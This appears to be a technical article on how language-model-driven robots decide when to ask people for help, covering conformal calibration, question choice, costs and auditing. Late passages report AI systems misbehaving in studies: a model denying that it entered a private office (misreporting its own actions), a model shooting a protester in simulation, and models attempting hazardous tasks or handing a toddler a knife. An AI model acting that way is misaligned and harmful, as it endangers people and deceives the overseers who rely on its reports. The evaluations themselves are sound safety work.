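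Telling the VLA to check the premises first didn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues tested this by adding a prompt to both the false and the valid instructions. In two models, the prompt reduced success with valid instructions more than it reduced completion of the original task under a false premise. The drops were 38.8 and 20.8 percentage points for π0-FAST, and 20.2 and 5.4 points for OpenVLA. None of the eight models improved on all four measures of how the robot moved.

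A VLA may need training to tell an unclear request from an impossible one, or a separate program that checks the instruction before the robot moves. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a VLA to detect false premises and offer a clarification or correction before acting. UPS could also catch some of these cases, because none of the predicted outcomes would match a request for a missing mug. But it would still ask for a demonstration, when the person only needs to be told that there is no mug.

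## Choosing the question and weighing its cost

Once a robot decides to ask for help, it must phrase the question. KnowNo gives it a prediction set, which is a list of steps worded for a planner. In the food-sorting test, the set might contain "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate". The blue plate is for foods the person likes and the green plate is for foods they dislike, so Ren and colleagues used simple rules to turn these options into "Do you like peanut butter or not?" For the kitchen robot and the two-armed robot, a language model wrote the question from the options in the set.

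The person can answer this question without knowing what the plates stand for. The question is easy to write because the two options differ in only one respect. When several objects fit a request, they may differ in several ways, such as color and size, so the robot has to choose which difference to ask about.

### The question that removes the most uncertainty

Suppose a person asks for "the cup" and there are four on the counter: a large red one, a small red one, a small blue one and a small green one. The robot can measure its uncertainty by entropy, this time with logarithms to base 2, so that two equally likely cups give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. The information gain of a question is the entropy the robot expects to remove by asking it:

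information gain = entropy now − sum over answers of p(answer) × entropy after that answer

| Question | Possible answers | Expected entropy left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which color? | red (2 cups), blue (1), green (1) | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 1.50 bits |
| Which size? | large (1 cup), small (3) | 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 | 0.81 bits |

The robot should ask about color first. If the answer is blue or green, it knows which cup to fetch. If the answer is red, it repeats the calculation for the two red cups and asks about size. On average this takes 1.5 questions, compared with 1.75 if it starts with size.

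The best question also depends on how likely each object is. If the robot gives the large red cup a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, asking about size gains 0.61 bits, while asking about color gains only 0.57.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) treats all candidate objects as equally likely. A vision-language model lists each object's color, size, shape, material, text and illustrations. A program picks the feature with the highest information gain, and the model writes a question that names the choices, such as "the red, orange or white one".

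Two features often have the same gain, but people may find questions about one easier to answer. Terashima and colleagues break these ties with a ranking from a survey of 1,200 people. Participants looked at a picture of an object, closed the picture and ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Text or color usually came first, and size came last for all six kinds of object. So if two cups differ in both color and size, the robot asks about color.

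In a test with 120 scenes, participants answered one question from each of three methods and ranked the questions by how easy they were to answer. The vision-language model then had to use the answer to find the right object.

| How the question was chosen | Right object found | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes any question | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model picks one feature to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |
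| Information gain, with the survey for ties | 88.5% | 1.36 |

When the model picked the feature itself, it sometimes asked an open question such as "Which color book would you like?" The full method named the available colors, which may explain part of its advantage. Terashima and colleagues didn't test information gain without the survey ranking, so it is unclear how much the ranking adds. The test also assumed perfect object detection and used scenes where one good question was enough.

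### Help requests before language models

Wording also matters when a robot needs a person to do something. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes robots that assembled IKEA furniture and sometimes couldn't reach a part. A plain "help me" would leave the person to work out the problem. *Single Assembly Robot in Search of Human Partner* (Knepper, Tellex and colleagues) gives a more useful example, "Please hand me the white table leg near you."

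To find such a request, the program uses a model of how people interpret language and chooses the wording w with the highest value of

p(person does what the robot needs | w, scene)

Suppose the robot needs the white leg beside the person, and there is another white leg across the room. With invented numbers, "hand me the white leg" might work with probability 0.5, and adding "near you" might raise this to 0.95. In the user study by Tellex and colleagues, people helped faster and more accurately after such requests than after fixed ones.

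Fong, Thorpe and Baur studied questions from remotely driven robots in *Robot, Asker of Questions* (2003). Their robots asked the operator about things they couldn't judge themselves, such as whether they could drive through an obstacle. The user study found that this dialogue helped people understand the robot's problems, but also that human help is a limited resource the robot has to manage carefully.

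Rosenthal, Veloso and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University faced this limit with the CoBots, wheeled robots without arms that asked passers-by to press elevator buttons. In a study of people in offices along the robot's route, several were willing to help, but their work limited when they could. An available person was not always nearby, so the researchers had the robot consider people's availability when it planned its route.

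### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes up a person's attention and delays the task, while a wrong guess may cost much more or hardly anything. Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is right. If an answer would settle the matter, the robot should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of failure > cost of asking

Suppose p is 0.9 and asking a question has a loss of 1. If failure has a loss of 5, as it might when the robot brings the wrong soda, the expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the robot should act. If failure has a loss of 100, as it might when the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave, the expected loss from acting is 10, so the robot should ask. Acting and asking have the same expected loss when failure has a loss of 10.

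The rule applies the value of information, a standard idea from decision theory. *CATWAY* (2026) proves a version for robot instructions. If the robot's probabilities are correct, asking is best exactly when the answer lowers the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar trade-off, based on expected regret, to model when people ask for clarification.

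The probabilities have to be correct. If a language model assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time, the real expected loss with the soda is 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the robot should have asked.

An answer may also fail to settle the matter. A person who asks for something unsafe may simply confirm the request, and *CATWAY* counts the risk that the robot then carries it out as part of the cost of asking. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include unhelpful and wrong answers. In their simulation, a robot arm has failed at a task and must diagnose the cause to choose a repair. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on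 its own diagnosis. The expected costs are

- acting: 11 − 10p
- asking: 6 − 1.5p

If the robot's diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The two are equal at 59%, and the robot should ask below that point. With perfect answers the break-even point would be 70%, so the robot should ask less often when answers are less reliable. The cost of the question itself matters even more. If that cost is 1, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 82%. If it is 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

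Pathak and Krishna gave these costs to six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and none properly adjusted how often it asked. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time at every cost, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the cost of asking was low. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on the model's measured accuracy and the stated costs instead of its confidence. An engineer can do this in a few lines of code.

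KnowNo doesn't account for these costs. With a target of 85%, it applies the same threshold to the soda and the bowl, so bringing the wrong drink counts as much as ruining the microwave. But it guarantees coverage even when the probabilities are poor. The cost rule needs accurate probabilities and a cost for each kind of failure, and it doesn't guarantee a success rate.

The cost rule can still help judge KnowNo's results. In the kitchen test, about 67 questions per 100 requests raised the number of correct plans from 62 to 87. Asking them is worthwhile if an average failure costs more than 2.7 times as much as a question.

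A measure that ignores how serious a failure is can mislead. *PACT* (2026), for example, divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. KnowNo would score 0.87 / 1.67 = 0.52 in the kitchen, and a robot that never asks would score 0.62. This ranking makes sense when the robot might bring the wrong soda, but not when it might put a metal bowl in a microwave.

### Setting limits on different kinds of loss

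Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, combine calibration with a wider choice of losses. Their method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning or RCIP, starts from what the person might want:

1. A model gives each possible intent a probability, and the program keeps those that reach a threshold.
2. A planner finds the best action for each remaining intent.
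3. The program merges intents that lead to the same action and adds up their probabilities.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks what the person wants.

Suppose a robot is sorting a carrot and can't tell whether the person calls one of the bins "vegetables" or "produce". The carrot goes into the same bin either way, so the robot doesn't ask. This agrees with the cost rule, because an answer has no value if it can't change what the robot does.

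The user chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a limit on the average loss. With invented numbers, putting the metal bowl in the microwave could have a loss of 1 and using the wrong drawer a loss of 0.05, with a limit of 0.01. A robot that chose the wrong drawer for 10% of requests and microwaved the metal bowl for 0.5% would just meet the limit:

0.10 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.01

A coverage target would count both kinds of failure equally and give this robot an error rate of 10.5%.

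To calibrate RCIP, a program tries many combinations of threshold and temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more or less even. For each combination, it uses the calibration examples to test the hypothesis that the average loss is above the limit, and it keeps the combination only if it can reject this hypothesis. Lidard and colleagues used 400 examples and accepted a 1% risk of an unlucky calibration set, as Ren and colleagues did.

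The user can set a separate limit on the help rate. If no combination meets both limits, the user finds out before the robot starts work. The guarantee on additional limits is weaker for tasks with several steps, because the robot may ask more after a mistake. If the robot may choose wrongly in 15% of tasks and the limit on asking is 30%, the help rate is only guaranteed to stay within 45%.

The table compares RCIP and KnowNo at about the same success rate. The help rate is the share of whole tasks in which the robot asked for help.

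| Test | Correct plans, RCIP | Help rate, RCIP | Correct plans, KnowNo | Help rate, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing another vehicle in narrow hallways (simulated) | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% |
| Moving around a home with a person (simulated) | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% |
| Sorting objects into bins (real arm) | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% |
| Sorting with two arms (real) | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% |

RCIP asked less often in every test, though the reduction was much smaller on the real robots. In the simulated home, it planned correctly in 86% of cases, apparently without asking anything, which is hard to explain because a robot that always took the most likely action planned correctly in only 61%. None of these tests weighted failures by the damage they would do, so the drawer-and-microwave calculation shows a use that the method allows but nobody has tested.

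### Finding out without asking a person

A robot can often get the missing information from another source, and the same comparison of costs applies. In the simulation by Pathak and Krishna, a small trained classifier could identify the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the forces on the robot's wrist and gripper, but only 55% of the time from camera images. The simulation assigned a cost of 0.5 to reading the robot's own sensors. When the cost of a question was 6 or more, reading the sensors was the best choice for four of the six models.

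Looking around helps when the answer is somewhere in the room. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, present CLUE, which controls a four-legged Spot robot with an arm. In one task, the robot has to find the barrel with hazardous content. It doesn't know where the barrels are or what the hazard is, so CLUE works in a loop:

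1. A language model writes down what it has confirmed, what it suspects and what it still needs to know.
2. A program searches a map, which the robot builds as it moves, for places that match a suspected object.
3. The robot goes to one of them and puts a specific question about the camera image to a vision-language model.
4. The language model updates its notes and chooses the next action.

In the barrel task, the robot rules out one false match, pulls tarps off two barrels and reads the signs underneath. CLUE completed 13 of 15 real tasks, each attempted once. A robot with step-by-step instructions completed 14, and one that planned everything from its first search of the map completed three. The extra checking made CLUE slower, at an average of 223 seconds per task compared with 175 for the robot with instructions.

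CLUE never asks a person anything, and one of its two failures suggests that it should. When someone said, "I need something to carry my robot outside," it suggested a packing box instead of a cart. It could not have found out what the person had in mind by looking further.

A person's movements may give their intention away. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, describe a drone that works beside a person and estimates which task the person is heading for. Each task gets the score

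exp(−0.3 × distance + 1.0 × alignment)

where distance is in meters and alignment is 1 if the person is moving straight towards the task, 0 if they are moving at right angles to it and −1 if they are moving away. A task 2 meters straight ahead scores 1.49, and one 4 meters to the side scores 0.30. If these are the only two tasks, the first gets a probability of 83%. The program also carries over part of its earlier estimate, so one odd step doesn't change the drone's plan.

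If the drone is at least 50% sure of the person's goal, it joins them when the task needs both of them and otherwise takes a different task. In real trials with a person steering a ground vehicle, the goal it rated most likely was correct 95% of the time. The team finished in 20.6 seconds on average, compared with 27.6 when the drone went to the nearest task. When people moved ambiguously in simulation, the estimate was right 71% of the time. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot chooses actions that lead people to show their goals.

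Fang and colleagues also built a separate mode in which the drone does ask questions, about which object the person means and whether it can fly past certain obstacles. For the obstacles, the program works out the cheapest order of questions. Each interruption costs 10, plus 1 for every obstacle the drone asks about. If V(s) is the lowest expected cost of finding the best path from the current state of knowledge s, then

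V(s) = lowest value of [10 + number of obstacles + expected V after the answers]

over all groups of obstacles the drone could ask about. V is zero once only one path is possible. Suppose a fire and a net might both block the way. Asking about both at once costs 12. Asking about the fire alone costs 11, and a later question about the net costs another 11. Asking separately is therefore cheaper only if the chance of needing the second question is below 1 in 11.

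In tests with three spoken commands to a real drone, the drone asked an average of 1.3 questions in this mode, compared with 2.7 when it asked about every uncertainty. It succeeded with all three commands either way, but with only one when it never asked. The program can't yet switch from watching to asking when the person's movements are unclear, which Fang and colleagues leave for future work.

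A robot can also pass a difficult request to a larger model. *DROM* (Pomponi, Felici and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot with 17 learned skills. A small language encoder turns the request into a list of numbers, which is compared with example requests for each skill. Conformal prediction sets how similar a request must be to count as a match. If the request clearly matches one skill, the robot carries it out without calling the large language model, which saves time. If the request is a longer task, the large model breaks it into a sequence of skills. A larger model may well interpret an unusual phrase correctly, but it can't settle a request as open as "the bowl".

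### Wrong answers and interruptions

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly. If they make a mistake 5% of the time, a robot that asks in 67% of trials loses up to 0.67 × 0.05, or about 3.4 percentage points of success. The loss may be smaller, since a person may pick another acceptable option by mistake. The loss adds up in longer tasks. The food-sorting robot asked at 58% of its three steps, or about 1.7 times per trial, so the same error rate could lower its success rate by almost 9 points.

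Setting a higher target can make up for some of this, but the robot then asks more questions, each with the same risk of a wrong answer. Asking can also make the robot more likely to choose wrongly. If its first choice is right in 97% of cases of a certain kind and people answer correctly in 95%, it should act without asking.

An error rate of 5% may be too low. Even with the best questions in the test by Terashima and colleagues, the model failed to find the right object 11.5% of the time. This figure includes mistakes by the participants and by the model that read their answers. At that rate, a robot that asks in 67% of trials would lose up to 7.7 points.

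Much of the problem can come from the robot misunderstanding the person's answer. Pathak and Krishna replaced answers that named the cause of a failure with more natural ones, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Final accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano, while two other models largely kept their accuracy. This is another reason to name the choices in the question, because the person is then likely to answer in words the robot can match. Adding context to the question may also help people answer it. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso reported in 2009 that people answered a robot's questions more accurately when it described the situation and gave its own guess.

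It is less clear how much questions annoy people. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) cites a study of robots asking for help in public, which found that people's willingness to help depended on whether the request was verbal, emotional or playful. Participants in the *VADER* (2024) user study felt able to help a robot when it asked. Neither result shows how people would feel about being asked many times a day.

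*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) limits repeated questions with an interruption cost that is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks only when its uncertainty is greater than this cost. Suppose the cost starts at 1.0 and falls by 0.1 per minute. A robot that considers two goals equally likely has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), so it waits a little over three minutes. With four equally likely goals, the entropy is 1.39, so it asks at once.

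The question costs in these calculations are mostly assumptions. Pathak and Krishna set the cost at 3 retries, Fang and colleagues at 10 plus 1 per obstacle, and *CATWAY* at 1, and none of these figures comes from people's reactions. In the failed-grasp example, raising the cost from 3 to 6 lowers the confidence threshold for asking from 59% to 24%. A household could set its own cost by saying how many needless questions it would tolerate to avoid one wrong drink or one ruined microwave.

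## Checking the system before relying on it

An engineer can check KnowNo's guarantee before a robot starts work and again while people are using the robot. The guarantee holds only under five conditions.

| Condition | What the records show when it fails | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New situations resemble the calibration set | The help rate moves away from its level on the calibration examples | Collect new examples in the new place |
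| The scene description is right | The robot acts without asking, on a sensible reading of a wrong list of objects | Calibrate with the robot's own camera and detector |
| The person answers truthfully | The robot asks, gets an answer and still does the wrong thing | Have the robot repeat the choice before a step it can't undo |
| The movement works | The plan is right but the task fails | Measure each skill separately and monitor it while it runs |
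| The model is unchanged since calibration | The help rate or the size of the prediction sets jumps on a certain date | Fix the model version and recalibrate after every update |

### When new situations differ from the examples

The coverage proof assumes that a new situation is drawn at random from the same source as the examples. That can stop being true suddenly, when the robot moves from an office kitchen to a family home, or gradually, as a household changes its habits. If the new requests are harder for the model, correct options get lower probabilities than they did in the examples, and more of them fall below the threshold. The guarantee also doesn't cover instructions written to mislead the robot, because they don't come from the same source as the examples.

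An engineer can look for a change without knowing any correct answers by comparing how often the robot asks for help with how often it asked on the calibration examples. If the calibration rate was 67%, random variation will usually produce between about 58 and 76 questions in 100 new requests, so a count of 45 or 85 means that something has changed. A low count is more worrying, since the robot may be confident about things that were never in the examples. A normal count doesn't rule out a change, because a model can be just as confident as before and wrong more often.

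The most direct remedy is to collect a new calibration set. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot that collects examples in the home where it will work, while the person there states what they meant. A few hours of labeling is little effort if the robot will stay in one kitchen for years. When new labels are hard to get, there are two statistical remedies.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and other statisticians proposed in 2019, reuses the old examples. It suits a change in the mix of situations, as long as each situation still has the same correct answer. Every example gets a weight:

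weight = share of such situations now / share of such situations during calibration

Take the 19 invented scores from the example with two bowls. Suppose 80% of requests in the office were for snacks and 20% were about cooking, and the four cooking examples had the scores 0.63, 0.70, 0.86 and 0.95. In the new home, half of the requests are about cooking. A snack example now has a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a cooking example has a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The program adds up the weights, starting from the lowest score, until it reaches a share 1 − ε of the total. The total includes the weight of the new situation, whose own score is unknown. With ε = 0.2:

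| New request | Total weight | Weight to reach | q̂ | Threshold (1 − q̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without weights | 20 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Snack | 20 | 16 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Cooking | 21.9 | 17.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The robot now keeps more options and asks more often, as it should in a home with more of the requests it finds difficult.

In practice nobody knows the exact weights, but an engineer can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old situations from new ones. This requires recordings from the new home, but they don't need to be labeled with correct answers. If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Weighting also makes the data less informative. In this example, the 19 weighted examples carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't help with a kind of request that never occurred in the calibration set, or with a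 change in the answers themselves, such as when "the usual cup" comes to mean a different cup.

Online conformal prediction adjusts the threshold while the robot works. In the version that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the program keeps a working error level and changes it after every request:

new level = old level + step × (ε − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the prediction set lacked the correct option and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.15 and a step of 0.02, the working level rises by 0.003 after each set that contains the correct option and falls by 0.017 after each miss. The level stays steady on average when 15% of the sets miss. This works for any sequence of situations, even if they don't resemble each other or the calibration set.

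This method guarantees only the long-run average share of misses. If the working level starts at 0.15, that share is certain to lie within 4.4 percentage points of the target after 1,000 requests. After 200 requests, the same formula allows a deviation of 22 points, which is almost no assurance. An easy period can also make the robot ask for help too rarely when a hard request comes, because a hundred requests without a miss would raise the working level from 0.15 to 0.45.

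Online adjustment depends on someone telling the robot about its mistakes. When the robot asks for help, the answer shows whether the correct option was in its set, but when it acts without asking, it may get no feedback. If it counts silence as success and people report only half of its misses, the reported miss rate will settle at 15% while the true rate settles at 30%.

### Errors in the description, the answer, the movement and the model

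KnowNo's language model chooses among options using a text description of the scene. Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter and the object detector misses the metal one. The model considers only the plastic bowl and gives it a high probability, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking which bowl the person meant. This mistake can't be found from the text log alone, so an auditor has to compare the log with the camera images.

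Ren and colleagues count this among the main limitations of their method and hope to include perception uncertainty in the calibration. An engineer can already do part of this by running the robot's own detector on every calibration example and having a person mark the correct option by looking at the real scene. If the detector missed the requested object, the correct option is usually "an option not listed here". The model will probably give that option a low probability, so the miss enters the calibration as a high nonconformity score like any other.

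However, such errors count toward the failure rate that the user accepts. If they affect 10% of situations, an 85% success target leaves 5% for all other mistakes. If they affect 20%, the threshold drops almost to zero and the robot asks nearly every time. Improving the detector would then be better than continuing to adjust the threshold.

Wrong answers from people are easier to find in the records, because they appear where the robot asked for help and still failed. Ren and colleagues assumed in their experiments that people helped faithfully, so human mistakes could make success rates several percentage points lower than the ones they reported. An audit should therefore include trials with the people who will use the robot. They should answer from wherever they would normally be, because someone in the next room can't see which bowl is in front of the robot.

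KnowNo's guarantee doesn't account for failed movements, an omission Yuan and colleagues criticize, but an engineer can allow for them when setting the target for correct plans. To complete 85% of tasks with skills that work 95% of the time, the robot needs correct plans in 0.85/0.95, or about 89%, of cases. With skills that work 86% of the time, as in Ren's kitchen, it would need correct plans in 99% of cases and would have to ask about almost everything. More reliable skills would then let it ask far fewer questions.

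Monitoring can limit the damage when a movement goes wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* presents a monitor called Sentinel, which makes two checks. A policy typically plans a short run of movements, carries out part of it and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel treats strong disagreement between the overlapping parts as a sign of erratic behavior. For the second check, a vision-language model judges whether the robot is making progress on the task, which can catch a robot that moves smoothly without advancing the task. Another method in the thesis traces failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them most, so that an engineer can remove the bad ones.

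The remaining condition is that the language model stays the same. Many robots call a model over the internet, and its provider may update it without the robot's owner noticing. Suppose the threshold is 0.21 and the old model gave the two bowls 0.44 and 0.41. If the new model gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot stops asking about bowls, even though the person's request is no clearer than before.

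Even a small change to the model can affect the scores. Ren and colleagues ran the kitchen requests with a version of PaLM 2-L further trained to follow instructions. Plan success was 86% and the help rate 67%, almost the same as with the ordinary version, but the average prediction set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86. KnowNo can make up for a weaker model by asking more questions, but only if its threshold was calculated for the model in use.

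Other behavior can change even more between models. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put five models in charge of the same simulated delivery robot. When a protester blocked a warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued its delivery. Astra 6.2, a later model from the same company, never shot anyone. An engineer can't assume that every upgrade will be an improvement, as this one would have been.

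The system needs recalibrating after any change to the language model, the prompt, the worked examples or the object detector. This is quicker if the calibration set records what each person wanted. A new model generates new options, so somebody must mark the correct ones again, but nobody has to set up the scenes again.

### How an average hides a class that always fails

The guarantee applies only to the average over all requests, so all five conditions can hold even if the robot fails every request of one kind. For example, if 150 of a household's 1,000 requests concern medicine, a robot that fails all 150 and completes the rest still meets an 85% target.

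KnowNo's threshold can produce almost this result. Suppose 59 of 400 calibration examples concern medicine. The model gives the correct option a probability of at most 0.05 in each of those 59, and at least 0.40 in each of the other 341. The ordinary rule with ε = 0.15 uses the 341st smallest nonconformity score, which is the highest one outside the medicine group, so the probability threshold for keeping an option is at least 0.40. The robot will then almost always keep the correct option for other requests and never keep it for requests about medicine.

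Under the stricter rule that Ren and colleagues use, the 357th score would fall in the medicine group here and lower the threshold to 0.05 or less. But the rule offers no protection if the bad class is smaller. With 40 medicine examples and 360 others, the 357th score again falls outside the medicine group.

Tests on real robot arms show that an average refusal rate can be misleading. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the results of RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three models each received five hazardous instructions 20 times. Claude Fable 5.1 refused on safety grounds in 20 of 100 trials, but this 20% average doesn't describe its behavior on any of the five tasks. It refused to stab a baby doll in all 20 trials and never refused in the 80 trials with a heated gas can, a toaster, a power bank in water and household chemicals.

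### A threshold for each group

Calibrating separately for each group, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes this. In the example with 59 medicine requests, the program would take the 51st smallest of their scores, which gives a threshold of 0.05 or lower. The robot would then keep nearly every option and ask each time someone wanted medicine. The frequent questions would be annoying but appropriate, since the model can't reliably choose the right answer for these requests.

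The other requests now also have their own threshold. With the shared threshold, the robot succeeded at nearly all of them. With a separate threshold at the same ε, the target is 85%, so the robot may ask fewer questions and fail more often. Protecting one group without lowering success on the others requires a stricter target for the others.

A request's group must depend only on what the robot can observe before it acts. Requests that mention medicine can form a group, but requests that the model gets wrong can't, because nobody knows in advance which ones those are. If a program assigns the groups, the guarantee applies to the groups as the program assigns them, so a medicine request that it labels as a snack request gets the threshold for snacks.

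Small groups also make the result less certain. With 59 examples, coverage typically deviates from 85% by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points with 400 examples. A group that needs a 1% error level, such as tasks involving blades or heat, requires at least 99 examples for a usable threshold.

Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a child is present or whether the stove is on, produce 1,024 groups, so most would contain none of the 400 examples. With enough features, every situation would be its own group, and Vovk proved that a guarantee at this level is of little use. Informally, a camera image almost never repeats exactly, so the calibration set contains no information about the correct answer in a particular scene unless we assume that similar scenes have similar answers. Without that assumption, the 400 examples would look the same whichever option, A to E, were correct in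 that scene.

A method that guaranteed 85% coverage in each of those five cases would have to include each option with at least 85% probability. The set would then contain, on average, at least 4.25 of the five options (0.85 × 5). The robot could satisfy such a guarantee without looking at the scene, by keeping all five options in a random 85% of situations and none in the rest.

Stronger statements are possible with further assumptions. For example, if the model's probabilities were exactly right for each request, the robot could read the chance of a mistake directly from them. They usually aren't, so a sensible compromise is for an engineer to choose a few groups of requests where failure would be serious and check the system on each.

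### What to measure

A success rate alone is not enough to evaluate a robot that can ask for help, because a robot that always asks meets any target if people answer correctly. An audit should report at least the following measures, overall and for each important group.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Robot that always asks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of trials in which the prediction set contained the correct option at every step | 100% |
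| Task success | share of trials in which the robot finished the right task | limited only by its skills |
| Help rate by step | steps with a question / all steps | 100% |
| Help rate by trial | trials with at least one question / all trials | 100% |
| Needless questions | clear requests with a question / all clear requests | 100% |
| Failures without a question | trials that failed although the robot never asked / all trials | 0% |

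An evaluation needs to report how often the robot asks for help both per step and per trial, because the two rates can differ. The sorting robot asked at 58% of its steps but interrupted its user in 92% of trials. To count needless questions, evaluators have to decide before the trials begin which requests are clear. Otherwise they may call a request ambiguous because the robot asked about it.

Failures in which the robot never asks for help deserve the most attention, because the person has no chance to step in. KnowNo's plan success metric doesn't separate them from harmless failures. In the kitchen test, 13% of plans were wrong. In some of these cases, the robot may have asked for help and the person may have stopped it because none of the options was right, which only wastes a minute. In others, the robot may have carried out the wrong step without asking, which could ruin a microwave.

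An auditor should also record what the robot attempted. In RoboHarm, the VLA MolmoAct2 completed only six of 100 hazardous tasks, but it couldn't refuse in words and often failed because it couldn't manage the movement. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 and completed 60. Its 37 failed attempts weren't a sign of caution, and neither were the failures of the VLAs that pursued impossible instructions. With a steadier arm, those 37 attempts might have ended in accidents.

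### How many trials are enough

The number of trials determines how much a measured rate can show. If a robot's true success rate is p and there are n independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a robot succeeds in 170 of 200 trials, its estimated success rate is 85%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Its true rate is therefore probably between about 80% and 90%. That is enough precision to rule out a rate of 75%, but not to tell 85% from 82% or to show that one robot at 88% is better than another at 85%.

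It also doesn't establish that the robot meets its target. An auditor would need at least 179 successes in 200 trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 85%. A robot with a true rate of 89%, about the average coverage under Ren's stricter rule, would pass this test slightly less than half the time. Reducing the margin of error from 5 percentage points to 2 would take about 1,200 trials.

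Success rates for each class of request are less precise than the overall rate. If 15% of requests concern medicine, 200 random trials include about 30 of them, with a standard error of 6.5 points at a success rate of 85%. Those 30 trials would reveal a total failure, but a drop from 85% to 75% could easily go unnoticed. A class that makes up 1% of requests would appear twice on average and has a 13% chance of not appearing at all. An auditor should therefore add trials for rare and dangerous classes, then weight the results by how often each class occurs to estimate the overall rate.

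If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Astra 6.2 shot nobody in 30 runs of one scene, but its true rate of shooting someone in that scene could still be nearly 10%. Showing that failures occur in less than 1% of cases takes about 300 trials without a failure.

For serious failures, even a 1% failure rate is far too high. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. One mistake a day would require an error rate of 0.01%. By the same rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 independent movements without a mistake.

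Only independent trials count in the formula. Twenty requests repeated ten times each produce 200 results, but these provide much less evidence about new requests than 200 different requests would. RoboHarm used five scenes and one wording for each instruction, so its 300 trials provide good evidence about those scenes but little about others.

### A model that behaves well in text

A test also has to resemble the robot's work. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, measured how much difference this makes. It tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios, once as written hypotheticals and once with the model controlling a simulated robot in the same situation.

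The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they caution that the rates don't reflect what would happen in ordinary use. The 30% is an estimate for one difficult scene, with a standard error of 4.6 points, and doesn't measure how often a household robot would meet such a scene. The comparison between text and robot is more informative because both were tested in the same situations. It indicates that a safety test in text alone can substantially overestimate how safely a model will control a robot.

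Whether a rule for asking would have prevented the knife incident depends largely on where the calibration examples came from. If an engineer had used written scenes, the model would have given the correct option a high probability in nearly all of them, so the threshold would have been high and the robot would rarely have asked. If the model had then mistaken the knife for a harmless object, or failed to notice that the person was a toddler, it would have been confident about the wrong scene, and the prediction set would probably have contained only the wrong step.

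Calibrating on examples from the simulated robot itself would have been better, because each misread scene would have added a high nonconformity score and made the robot ask more often. But if scenes with a toddler and a knife made up 1% of the calibration set, there would be only four among 400 examples. Setting the threshold at the 357th-lowest score allows 43 examples to score higher, so the robot could get all four wrong and still meet its target. These scenes would need to be calibrated as a separate group, and the robot would have to recognize when it was in one.

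Even then, the question might not help. If the robot is holding something it has misidentified as a spoon and asks, "Shall I bring the spoon?", a parent in another room will say yes. Showing the parent the camera image would be safer than asking in words, because the image doesn't depend on whether the model has identified the object correctly.

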